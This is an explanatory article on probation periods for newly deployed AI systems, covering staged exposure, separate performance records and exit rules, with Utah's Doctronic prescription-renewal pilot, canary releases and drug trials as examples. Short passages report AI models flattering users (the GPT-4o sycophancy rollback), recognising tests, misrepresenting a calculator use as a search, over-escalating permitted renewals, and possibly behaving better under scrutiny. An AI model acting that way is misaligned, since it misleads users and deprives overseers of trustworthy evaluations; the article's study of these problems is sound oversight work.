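# Probation periods for newly deployed AI systems: staged introduction, separate performance records and when they can end

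## What a probation period for an AI system is

A probation period for an AI system is the first period of real use, in which an organisation limits how much the system can affect, records its results separately from everyone else's, and decides at the end whether to widen its use, continue as before or withdraw it. Hospitals, software companies and AI laboratories all do something similar, under various names and with varying rigour. Tests before launch leave much unknown about how a new system will behave at work, and limiting its early use helps the organisation find faults after fifty cases rather than fifty thousand, when they have done less harm.

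Suppose a pension office receives 1,000 letters a week and buys an AI system to answer them. For the first twelve weeks, the office gives the system 50 randomly chosen letters a week. This is limited exposure, where exposure means the number of people, cases or decisions the system can affect at a given stage. A clerk reads every reply before it goes out (prior review). The office logs errors in the system's drafts on their own sheet (the separate record). It also counts errors, by the same rules, in clerks' replies to a random batch of letters answered in the same weeks. Those letters are the control group. Without them, the office could not tell whether four errors in a hundred is bad or normal for pension letters.

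Before the system handles its first letter, the manager writes down an exit rule, the condition for lifting the restrictions. Under this rule, if the drafts contain no more errors than the clerks' own replies after 600 letters, the system's share rises to 200 a week and the clerk reads only a sample. As a way back, the office keeps enough experienced clerks to take over all the letters again the next morning. Reimposing a lifted restriction is called demotion.

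The sheet has to hold each draft as the system produced it, before the clerk's corrections. Otherwise the office measures the combined work of the system and the clerk.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out a scheme with nearly the same parts for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. An agent advances one skill at a time, from watching, to drafting work that a person reviews in full, to doing work that a person approves, to working independently under monitoring. Each promotion requires a low and falling rate of human corrections and a person's recorded approval. If quality drops, the agent is demoted automatically. Weber and Taneja work for a company that builds such software, and their trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with another language model as judge. The trial illustrates how the scheme works but does not establish whether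 the promotion rule would pick out reliable systems.

### Removing the parts one at a time

The office could drop any one of the five parts and keep the other four. If it gave the system all 1,000 letters, for example, clerks would still read every draft and the exit rule would still apply, but any errors they missed would reach twenty times as many pensioners. The office would also lose its control group, because clerks would no longer answer any letters themselves.

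Without prior review, the office sends out 50 unchecked replies a week. If one in ten is wrong, five pensioners a week get bad advice, and the office finds out through complaints or a later audit. This is still a probation period, though it is worse for those pensioners than one with prior review.

Without a separate record, the system's errors are easy to miss. If clerks make a mistake in 2% of letters and the system in 10%, then with 950 letters from clerks and 50 from the system, the office's overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.4%, which most managers would attribute to normal variation. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide to running software services, uses similar arithmetic for web traffic to show that a new version's faults barely change the total but become obvious once engineers split the figures by version.

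An office that has no rule for ending probation lifts the restrictions when somebody tires of them, or never lifts them. An office that lets its clerks go in week three may have no way to return to its old process. If it finds in week twelve that the system errs five times as often as the clerks did, it keeps using the system anyway. Going back to earlier software is easier, because the old version can stay on a server. Under *Statement 36* of the Australian government's AI standard, agencies should return automatically to the last stable version when a failure defined in advance occurs, and have people analyse any other failure.

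A probation period is defined by limited exposure, a separate performance record and a decision at the end. Prior review is an extra protection, and being able to return to what was used before makes withdrawing the system a real choice.

### Neighbouring practices

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) groups silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts as forms of controlled deployment before broad release. But these practices put different things at risk and are used to answer different questions.

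Pre-deployment testing takes place before anyone relies on the system, and it can miss problems that appear in use. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that reached specialist-level accuracy in a large study of past cases but failed in Thailand, where poor lighting and limited internet bandwidth led it to reject images or time out. Testers have since come closer to real conditions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations: engineers remove the old model's last reply and have the candidate model write a new one. Models often recognise ordinary tests, and replay helps with this too. GPT-5.2 classified traditional tests as tests almost every time, but did so for only 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic.

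*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the method, compares the forecasts with what happened after release. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. One forecast was badly wrong: GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 21 times as often as predicted. The method replays a single reply, so no user can react to it, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Good testing reduces the uncertainty that a probation period has to cover, but some remains.

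In shadow mode, the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Medical researchers call this a silent trial, and *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists the names "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation". *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital, which tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds to predict which infants will need surgery for an obstruction. The model had scored 0.90 on held-back images from the original data, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. On 523 kidneys from new patients it scored 0.50 and flagged every one as obstructed, but no child's treatment depended on its output. Most of the drop came from the file format, because the team had developed the model on JPEGs and the new images were PNGs. Converting them to JPEGs raised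 the score to about 0.85, while adjusting for the new patients' younger age and for the side of the body barely helped. A retrained version scored 0.91 or better on a further 711 kidneys.

Because nobody sees the output in shadow mode, it can't test whether people would rely on the output too heavily, misread it or ignore it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. They overwhelmingly reported technical accuracy, with much less about how people and the system work together. Shadow mode is best understood as a stage before probation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, makes the same distinction. Its example policy only records output in "shadow" mode and requires full human review in "trial" mode.

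Even a small, carefully recorded pilot is not a probation period if nobody has committed to making a decision when it ends. For example, a pension office might try a system for three months, write a report, and then keep using the system because the contract renewed automatically.

An A/B test gives two versions to comparable groups of users and compares the results. It looks like probation, but the organisation measures something different. *Canary Release* (2014) advises engineers to keep the two purposes separate, because a trial release is for detecting faults and an A/B test is for testing a hypothesis, often about what users prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can go wrong. Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the company tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour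 "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they believe) and relied on the users' approval. It began withdrawing the update within days of release. The trial had exposed few users and the comparison was sound, but approval was the wrong thing to measure because flattery raises it.

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes certain rules for a firm for a limited time and under supervision. Probation instead limits how much the system does. The two can be combined, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, but a firm in a sandbox might also serve all its customers from the first day.

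### Two hard cases

If the supplier updates the pension office's system every week, the 600 letters come from twelve versions, with 50 letters each, and it is no longer obvious what has been on probation. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) argue that the usual sequence of developing a model, freezing it and deploying it suits language models poorly, because their behaviour shifts with users and prompts even when the model stays fixed. They would continuously evaluate the whole arrangement, including the users, the interface and the update mechanism, though they accept that the risks of continual learning might outweigh its benefits in surgical robotics or in systems with no human in the loop.

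Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, presumes the opposite. When an update bears on the evidence behind an agent's permissions, the agent should not keep those permissions merely because it has kept its name. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, likewise provides for automatic demotion when a model upgrade worsens the measured results. Many changes fall between a corrected typo and a new model, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists as an open question which changes call for a full new evaluation and which for limited retesting.

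The definition still applies in this case if the office decides beforehand what it is judging. It can put each version on probation, but it will rarely gather enough letters to judge one before the next arrives. Or it can put the supplier's whole service on probation, updates included, so that a bad version in week nine counts against the service. It would still need weekly figures, because an average over twelve versions can hide a dangerous one.

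The other hard case is a system that a million people use on its first day. If the company has 500 million users, the new system reaches 0.2% of them, leaving a very large control group for comparison. But a fault that harms one user in 10,000 will still harm a hundred people that day. Because the damage depends on the absolute number of users, a low percentage alone cannot establish that exposure is limited. The company also has to be able to accept the worst fault it can reasonably foresee at that number.

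A launch to all users is not a probation period, however closely engineers watch it. After a small trial, OpenAI launched its April 2025 update this way. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear to the company, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but nothing limited how many users were exposed in the meantime.

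### Four practices behind the idea

In clinical trials, researchers first give a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety, then to larger groups to look for benefit and to compare it with existing treatment or a placebo. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) adapted these phases to AI in health care, considering both the similarities and the differences between testing drugs and testing AI.

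During employee probation, an employer supervises a new worker more closely for a fixed period before confirming them in the job. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* reports a related proposal that medical AI complete a supervised "residency" before it is licensed. The comparison with employees has limits because, as Shajari points out, software agents do not respond to career prospects or reputation as staff do.

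In a canary release, engineers send a small share of traffic to a new version of a program for a limited time and compare its performance with that of the version handling the rest. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because the birds succumbed to gas before people did.

AI laboratories stage their releases by opening a model to selected users before the public. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers give feedback before launch.

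### The argument in five premises

The case for a probation period rests on five premises, and each has a serious objection.

1. A small first stage limits harm and still shows the faults that matter. Rare faults can escape it: as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, recall, it was a database of incident reports from general use that helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.
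2. Results can be credited to the AI or to others. When a person reviews every output the two are hard to separate, and Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.
3. Enough cases accumulate to support a claim of reliability. A stage small enough to be safe may be too small for that, since even 50 faultless letters cannot rule out an error rate of one in twenty.
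4. Conduct during probation predicts conduct afterwards. Users, cases and the system itself all change once the restrictions go, and a model that detects scrutiny may behave better under it.
5. Those in charge decide by the record. Managers who have already promised the savings, or who see a competitor launching, have strong reasons to widen the system's use whatever the figures are.

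## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Since December 2025, an AI system has handled prescription renewal requests from patients in Utah. Doctronic, the New York startup behind it, agreed with the state on a three-phase probation period in which doctors check every decision at first and eventually only a sample. The contract, the early results and the critics' letters are all public.

### The agreement

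The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. Despite the word "draft", two state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Utah normally allows only licensed practitioners to authorise a renewal, but the state's licensing division will not enforce that rule against Doctronic's system for 12 months. Patients keep their right to sue. The 12 months began at signature. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the system went live only in December, so Doctronic lost more than a month of its first term. It can ask for one extension of up to a year.

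A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is allowed to renew about 190 drugs, from vitamin C to the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, but not to start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

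| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with doctors, share of renewals that reach the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

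Every month Doctronic must send the state's AI office a report that counts the AI's approvals and denials separately. For each group, the company gives the number of cases a doctor reviewed and how often the doctor agreed. The split matters because a wrong approval keeps a patient on a drug that no longer suits them, while a wrong denial delays one they need. The report also covers complaints, observations from Doctronic's doctors, and excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases.

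The list omits some useful figures. Doctronic does not have to break its results down by drug. It must report harm to patients only if it "becomes aware" of it, and it has no duty to look for harm until an annual review of outcomes in phase three. The agreement also does not require a control group of renewals that ordinary clinics handled over the same months. The reviewing doctors give a second opinion on each case, but they start from the AI's answer and do not take the patient's history again.

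Doctronic must clearly identify every AI-generated renewal to the pharmacist as the work of an AI system, and the pharmacist can send any of them to a Doctronic doctor. The agreement doesn't specify how the notice should look. According to Drug Topics (2026), the prescription lists a Doctronic physician as the prescriber. The state has promised not to discipline doctors whose only part in a renewal is having their name on it. In the later phases, the named doctor may never have looked at the renewals, and a pharmacist who notices a run of odd ones needs the AI notice to know this.

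### Phases without pass marks

None of the measures in the table has a pass mark. Doctronic must report its "physician concordance rate", for instance, but neither the review protocol nor the rest of the agreement sets a minimum. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds", but these determine when the system hands a single case to a doctor, and the agreement doesn't give their values. Another clause commits Doctronic to "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care but doesn't define it in numbers. As written, phase one ends with the 250th patient, regardless of what the doctors found in their reviews.

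The AI office may still prescribe further safeguards or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials described the phases more strictly than the contract does. They wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, but gave no numerical threshold. Utah therefore has wide discretion to hold the system back, but outsiders have no rule they could use to check whether a phase should end.

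Published accounts differ on whether the figure of 250 refers to prescriptions, requests or patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system handles that class on its own. Drug Topics refers to the first 250 requests. The agreement uses the number twice, both times for patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also uses it for patients. Since the parties can change the agreement only in writing, 250 patients is the best reading.

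The version with drug classes would have been much stricter. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, so at 250 prescriptions per class, doctors would have checked at least 2,250 in advance. Phase one's 250 patients average little more than one per drug across about 190 drugs if each renews a single prescription, so the doctors could easily finish the phase without checking any prescriptions for flecainide.

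The sources also conflict over phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company samples 10% of cases at that stage. Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for those 1,000 patients, and the state's letter of April 2026 also says a clinician reviews the prescription soon after it goes out. The state's two documents agree and carry more weight, unless the director of the AI office has since used the power to amend the protocol in writing. If a fault affected one patient in 200, or five of the 1,000, doctors reviewing every decision would see all five cases, while a random 10% sample would have a 59% chance of containing none.

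### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah released figures for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

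In about two of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription and neither doctor was satisfied. In about nine, it held back when a doctor would have gone ahead. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the AI office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is reasonable in a first phase, because a patient sent to a doctor unnecessarily loses some time, whereas an unsuitable renewal can last 90 days.

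The 91% agreement rate is fairer than the 97%, which overstates the system's performance. Second doctors saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. They overruled about two-thirds of those objections, which suggests that doctors often disagree about such cases. If they had also rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved, they would probably have objected to some.

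In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a discussion with the medical board, Utah state officials nevertheless reported that, in the early data, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The published percentages can't establish whether this is true. To find out how often doctors agree with each other, the state would need to have two doctors independently judge the same random batch of requests.

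Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They work for a company that wants the system to succeed, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the system failed to ask, the physician and the AI could reach the same wrong decision. The AI office has started an independent review of the data.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months, so if the state was keeping to the limit in the contract, probably fewer than 250 patients had gone through it. Some patients made several requests. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come straight back to renew a second or third prescription. If there were 200 requests, the 2% figure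 would represent about four cases, and two more or fewer would change it by half.

The percentages also don't show how serious the disagreements were. An earlier update from about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic rated each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk, and none was rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

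The same update contains little about benefits. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety figures first and leave economic and public health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients, for later. This order makes sense because reports of injuries shouldn't have to wait for a cost study. But officials may have to decide on phase two with some evidence about the risks and almost none about the benefits to patients.

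Doctronic may also change the system before the count is complete. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found some escalations unnecessary. The AI office wrote that it was in no rush for that. Cases from before such a change would be weak evidence about the retuned system. The agreement provides for regular updates and feedback into training but has no rule that an update restarts the count of 250. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned in JAMA Health Forum that once an institution has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to alter it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at first.

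### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, sent a letter strongly recommending that the AI office suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn from experience.

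Their medical argument was that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This harm would barely show in Doctronic's monthly reports, because it builds up slowly and another doctor is likely to discover it.

The directors of the AI office and the licensing division refused the next day. They wrote that a licensed physician still reviewed every decision in phase one, so the programme was already operating at the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggested changes. They also objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting, and invited it to go through the pilot's data with them.

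Their answer is convincing for phase one but doesn't address phase two. After the 250 patients in phase one, prescriptions go to the pharmacy before any doctor sees them. The American College of Physicians objected to this later stage, opposing any system that approves renewals without a doctor's review at the time. The state says doctors will check soon afterwards, which would limit how long a mistake lasts, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

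The board's argument also has a gap. It compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, but Doctronic's proposal says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The pilot replaces careful judgment with a questionnaire if the board is right about ordinary practice, but many patients will answer more questions than they do now if Doctronic is right. A control group of ordinary renewals could have shown which is right, but the agreement doesn't provide for one.

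Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills up front, and that the state was mostly accepting "the company's word on good faith". Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 telehealth urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the study, nobody had independently reviewed it, and it tested diagnosis rather than the decision to keep a patient on a drug. A silent trial on real renewal requests would have given the state relevant figures before any patient relied on the system. Phase one collects much the same data later, with a doctor checking the AI's decisions before they reach the patient.

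The slides for the board list the state's changes to the pilot, including outside validation of Doctronic's figures, clearer terms on liability, and tighter requirements on health records and continuity of care. Health records directly affect the quality of the reviews, since the system had relied on Surescripts, a photograph and the patient's own answers. The AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May discusses whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's regular doctor's records. Officials also removed one drug, which the slides do not name, from the list and clarified the process for certain others. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had since set up a joint working group.

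### Autumn 2026 and the other pilots

Fierce Healthcare published the last clear report of the pilot's stage about seven months in, when doctors were still approving every renewal in advance. The first term was due to end in late October 2026 unless the AI office granted an extension. On 9 October, Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots. It is unclear whether the system has since entered phase two, or why phase one has lasted so long. Officials may have been holding the system back until they were satisfied, which would be a stricter standard than the one in the contract. Or too few patients may have signed up, in which case it is not yet known what the state will do when the 250th arrives.

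Utah did set pass marks for a later pilot, in which Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The phases are the same size as Doctronic's. According to a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows up to four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

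Doctronic's early results, whether 91% or 97%, would miss the first of these thresholds. The comparison is rough because Legion's list of drugs is far narrower and the fact sheet does not specify whether unnecessary escalations count as disagreements. If they don't, a company can raise its agreement rate by having the system pass every doubtful case to a doctor. Even so, a system can fail Legion's rule, and Doctronic's phases include no comparable test.

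In October 2026 the state went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's system to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Starting a treatment is a harder decision than continuing one, since there is no earlier prescription from a doctor to check against. Doctronic's record is of limited help in judging Nolla's system, because it comes from a different company's system doing a different task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla's parent company starts the 12-month term on the day the system becomes available to customers, so Nolla will not lose part of its term to preparation as Doctronic did.

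Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new round also covers physical therapy after childbirth and brings in outside evaluators. Bruce lists a fourth company, August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Officials had asked the medical board to help them assess about 40 further proposals.

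They also asked what it thought should follow the pilots. Under one model in the State of Utah's slides, regulators would license AI systems roughly the way states license physicians. The federal Food and Drug Administration would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce the rules afterwards.

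## Limited exposure in software releases and clinical trials

Utah began with 250 patients. The first premise in the case for probation is that an initial stage this small can limit harm and still reveal the faults that matter. Software engineers and drug developers have relied on this assumption for decades, and their experience is the best evidence of when it holds.

### The arithmetic of exposure

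When a fault strikes case by case, the harm from a bad release is roughly:

harm = share exposed × failure rate × cases per hour × hours until rollback

Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases an hour and a new version gets 2% of them wrong. If engineers use it for every case and take three hours to notice the fault and roll back (return to the previous version), 600 cases go wrong. If they start with 1% of cases and take the same three hours, six go wrong.

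Engineers may need longer to notice the fault at the 1% stage, because they see two failures an hour instead of the 200 an hour at full launch. But the 1% stage would have to run for 300 hours to cause as many failures as the full launch did in three.

The next table adds a 10% stage. Each small stage lasts 24 hours if nobody notices a problem, and engineers need three hours in the stage where they notice one.

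| Release | Time at 1% | Time at 10% | Time at 100% | Cases that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | – | – | 3 hours | 600 |
| Staged, fault found at 1% | 3 hours | – | – | 6 |
| Staged, fault found at 10% | 24 hours | 3 hours | – | 108 |
| Staged, fault found at 100% | 24 hours | 24 hours | 3 hours | 1,128 |

In the last row, the staged release causes almost twice as much harm as the full launch because the faulty version runs for two extra days. Releasing in small stages helps only if somebody finds the faults during those stages.

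Google treats harm as proportional to the traffic exposed to a new release, but warns that this leaves out incidents such as data leaks. An AI agent that serves 1% of customers but can read the whole customer database could leak everyone's details in a single case. To prevent this, the organisation has to limit what the system can access as well as how many people it serves.

### How engineers run a canary release

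Engineers first decide how much traffic the new version (the canary) will get and for how long. The canary must receive a representative mix of requests, so it needs more traffic in a service that answers many kinds of request than in one that gets the same request repeatedly. The trial should also cover busy hours, because performance faults usually appear only under heavy load. For slow jobs such as video encoding, it has to last at least as long as one job. But a team that releases daily can't run a week-long trial unless it runs several at once, which Google strongly advises against because overlapping trials make each other's results harder to interpret.

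The engineers then choose what to measure. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures and ranking them by how well they reflect problems users would notice, so failed requests and slow responses come before memory use. In the first and smallest stage, engineers look for obvious problems such as crashes. Later stages have enough traffic for subtler measures.

Software usually scores each release. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that checks every code and configuration change at the company. Each check has a measurement, a threshold and a list of the stages where it applies. The threshold can be a fixed limit, such as errors in fewer than 1% of requests, or a comparison with machines still running the old version, which cancels out daily and weekly swings. After a waiting period, the change moves to the next stage if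 it passes. If it fails, most of Meta's release systems roll it back automatically, while others pause and call an engineer.

Engineers at Meta can switch off a check in the smallest stages, where there is too little traffic for a meaningful result. This avoids false alarms, but the safest stage may then test for very little.

Time alone is also weak evidence. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary tool for robots and other physical agents, includes a test to confirm that a version is promoted even if it received no traffic during its waiting period. The tool also ignores cases that are still waiting for a human ruling, so a new version could advance before anyone has ruled on its most doubtful decisions. An exit rule for an AI system should therefore require a minimum number of completed cases, however many days have passed.

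### What automated checks catch

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe Gandalf, software that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's engineers release a change to a test environment, then to canary and pilot regions, and then to increasingly large parts of the cloud. Gandalf matches faults anywhere in the cloud against the time and place of each update, and stops an update that it identifies as the cause. It makes a first decision in about five minutes, using data from an hour either side of the change, and a second in about three hours, using up to 30 days of data.

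Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs, and 92.4% of its alarms about those updates were correct. It kept 99.2% of the updates it flagged from reaching full production.

Li and colleagues also report 100% recall for these updates, where recall is the share of real faults that the system catches. They mean that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller faults. They report 99.8% recall for updates to the services that manage the cloud, which seems inconsistent with their own counts. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, or 95%, which is still impressive but implies one miss in 20 rather than one in 500. The 99.8% figure matches the share of all 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing.

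Most catastrophic faults on Azure appeared within an hour of an update, but a few took longer. One network update crashed machines 24 to 72 hours later because its installer had skipped one hardware revision and left old firmware running with new drivers. Another fault appeared only in a region in southern France, late in the rollout, and affected three customer subscriptions.

Releasing an update in several stages also gives people a chance to correct a bad decision. When Gandalf blocked one update in the canary regions, the team responsible for it insisted that the faults were unrelated, and the release manager asked to override the block. Gandalf blocked the update again in the pilot regions. This time the team investigated properly, found that its update had caused the faults, and fixed it before it reached production.

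KL and colleagues' newer figures mostly concern false alarms, which Meta cut from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that Meta's own count was only slightly too low. Reducing false alarms matters because engineers who get too many stop investigating them. But KL and colleagues acknowledge that a company can also reduce false alarms by loosening its checks until they catch nothing. They estimate missed faults for individual checks but publish no figure for the company as a whole.

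An AI service would probably do worse than either company. Most of these checks look for crashes, errors and delays, which computers can count within seconds. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong retirement date produces none of these signs. Somebody has to read the answer and know that it is wrong, so rollback can take weeks instead of hours.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers worldwide. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines and hospitals.

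CrowdStrike staged the release of new versions of its program, but not this kind of update. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The unstaged updates were small, frequent files that tell the program which attack techniques to look for, and CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data rather than code.

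CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template for the new files that had 21 input fields, when the program supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as every file accepted any value in the 21st field. One of the files sent on 19 July was the first to check that field, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

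CrowdStrike had released four earlier files of this type in March and April without trouble, and it lists those successes among its reasons for trusting the new ones. But no earlier file had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field would work. The pension office can have the same problem. If its first 600 letters are all about changes of address, a perfect record is little evidence of how the system will handle a disputed widow's pension.

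The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Ten days later, on 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations as back online. When a fault does lasting damage, the final term in the formula has to be time until recovery rather than time until rollback.

A canary release would very probably have caught this fault. Machines crashed the next time Windows sent the program a message of the relevant kind, so the crashes would have appeared quickly and been hard to miss. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now sends these files to a canary group first, then to gradually wider groups, with a waiting period after each.

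### The three phases of a drug trial

Drug developers widen exposure over years rather than hours, and ask a different question at each phase.

| Phase | Main question | Typical size | Common reason to stop | Share of drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people | Serious side effects | 35–60% |
| II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred patients | Too few patients respond | About 60% |
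| III | Does it do better than existing treatment or a placebo? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Interim results show harm, clear benefit or little hope of benefit | About 40% |

The failure rates for phases I and II are historical averages from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and the phase III rate is a rough long-run figure. Cancer drugs do worse than most, with less than a 5% chance of passing all three phases.

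Researchers write the stopping rules for a clinical trial before the first patient takes the drug. In a traditional phase I cancer trial, doctors give three patients a low dose. If none of them has a serious side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and if two or more patients at that dose have serious side effects, the doctors stop increasing it.

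Many phase II trials include an early check on whether the drug works. In one standard plan, researchers treat ten patients and stop the trial if fewer than two respond. This rule ends the trial early 74% of the time if the drug helps only 10% of patients, and 15% of the time if it helps 30%, so a small first stage can reject good drugs or pass bad ones. In phase III, an independent committee reviews interim results and usually recommends stopping for benefit only if the evidence is very strong, because repeated checks raise the risk of mistaking chance for a benefit. Doctronic's phases in Utah have no equivalent of these rules.

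Passing phase I of a clinical trial is weak evidence that a drug will pass phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that drugs discovered with AI have succeeded in phase I nearly 90% of the time, well above the usual rate, but in phase II only about 40%, which is average. IQVIA (2026), a company that tracks the drug industry, gives a lower phase I figure of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three years. One explanation for the difference between phases is that these programmes mostly target well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely, but a safe drug may still do nothing for the disease. An AI system can likewise cause no harm in a cautious first stage and still turn out to be useless.

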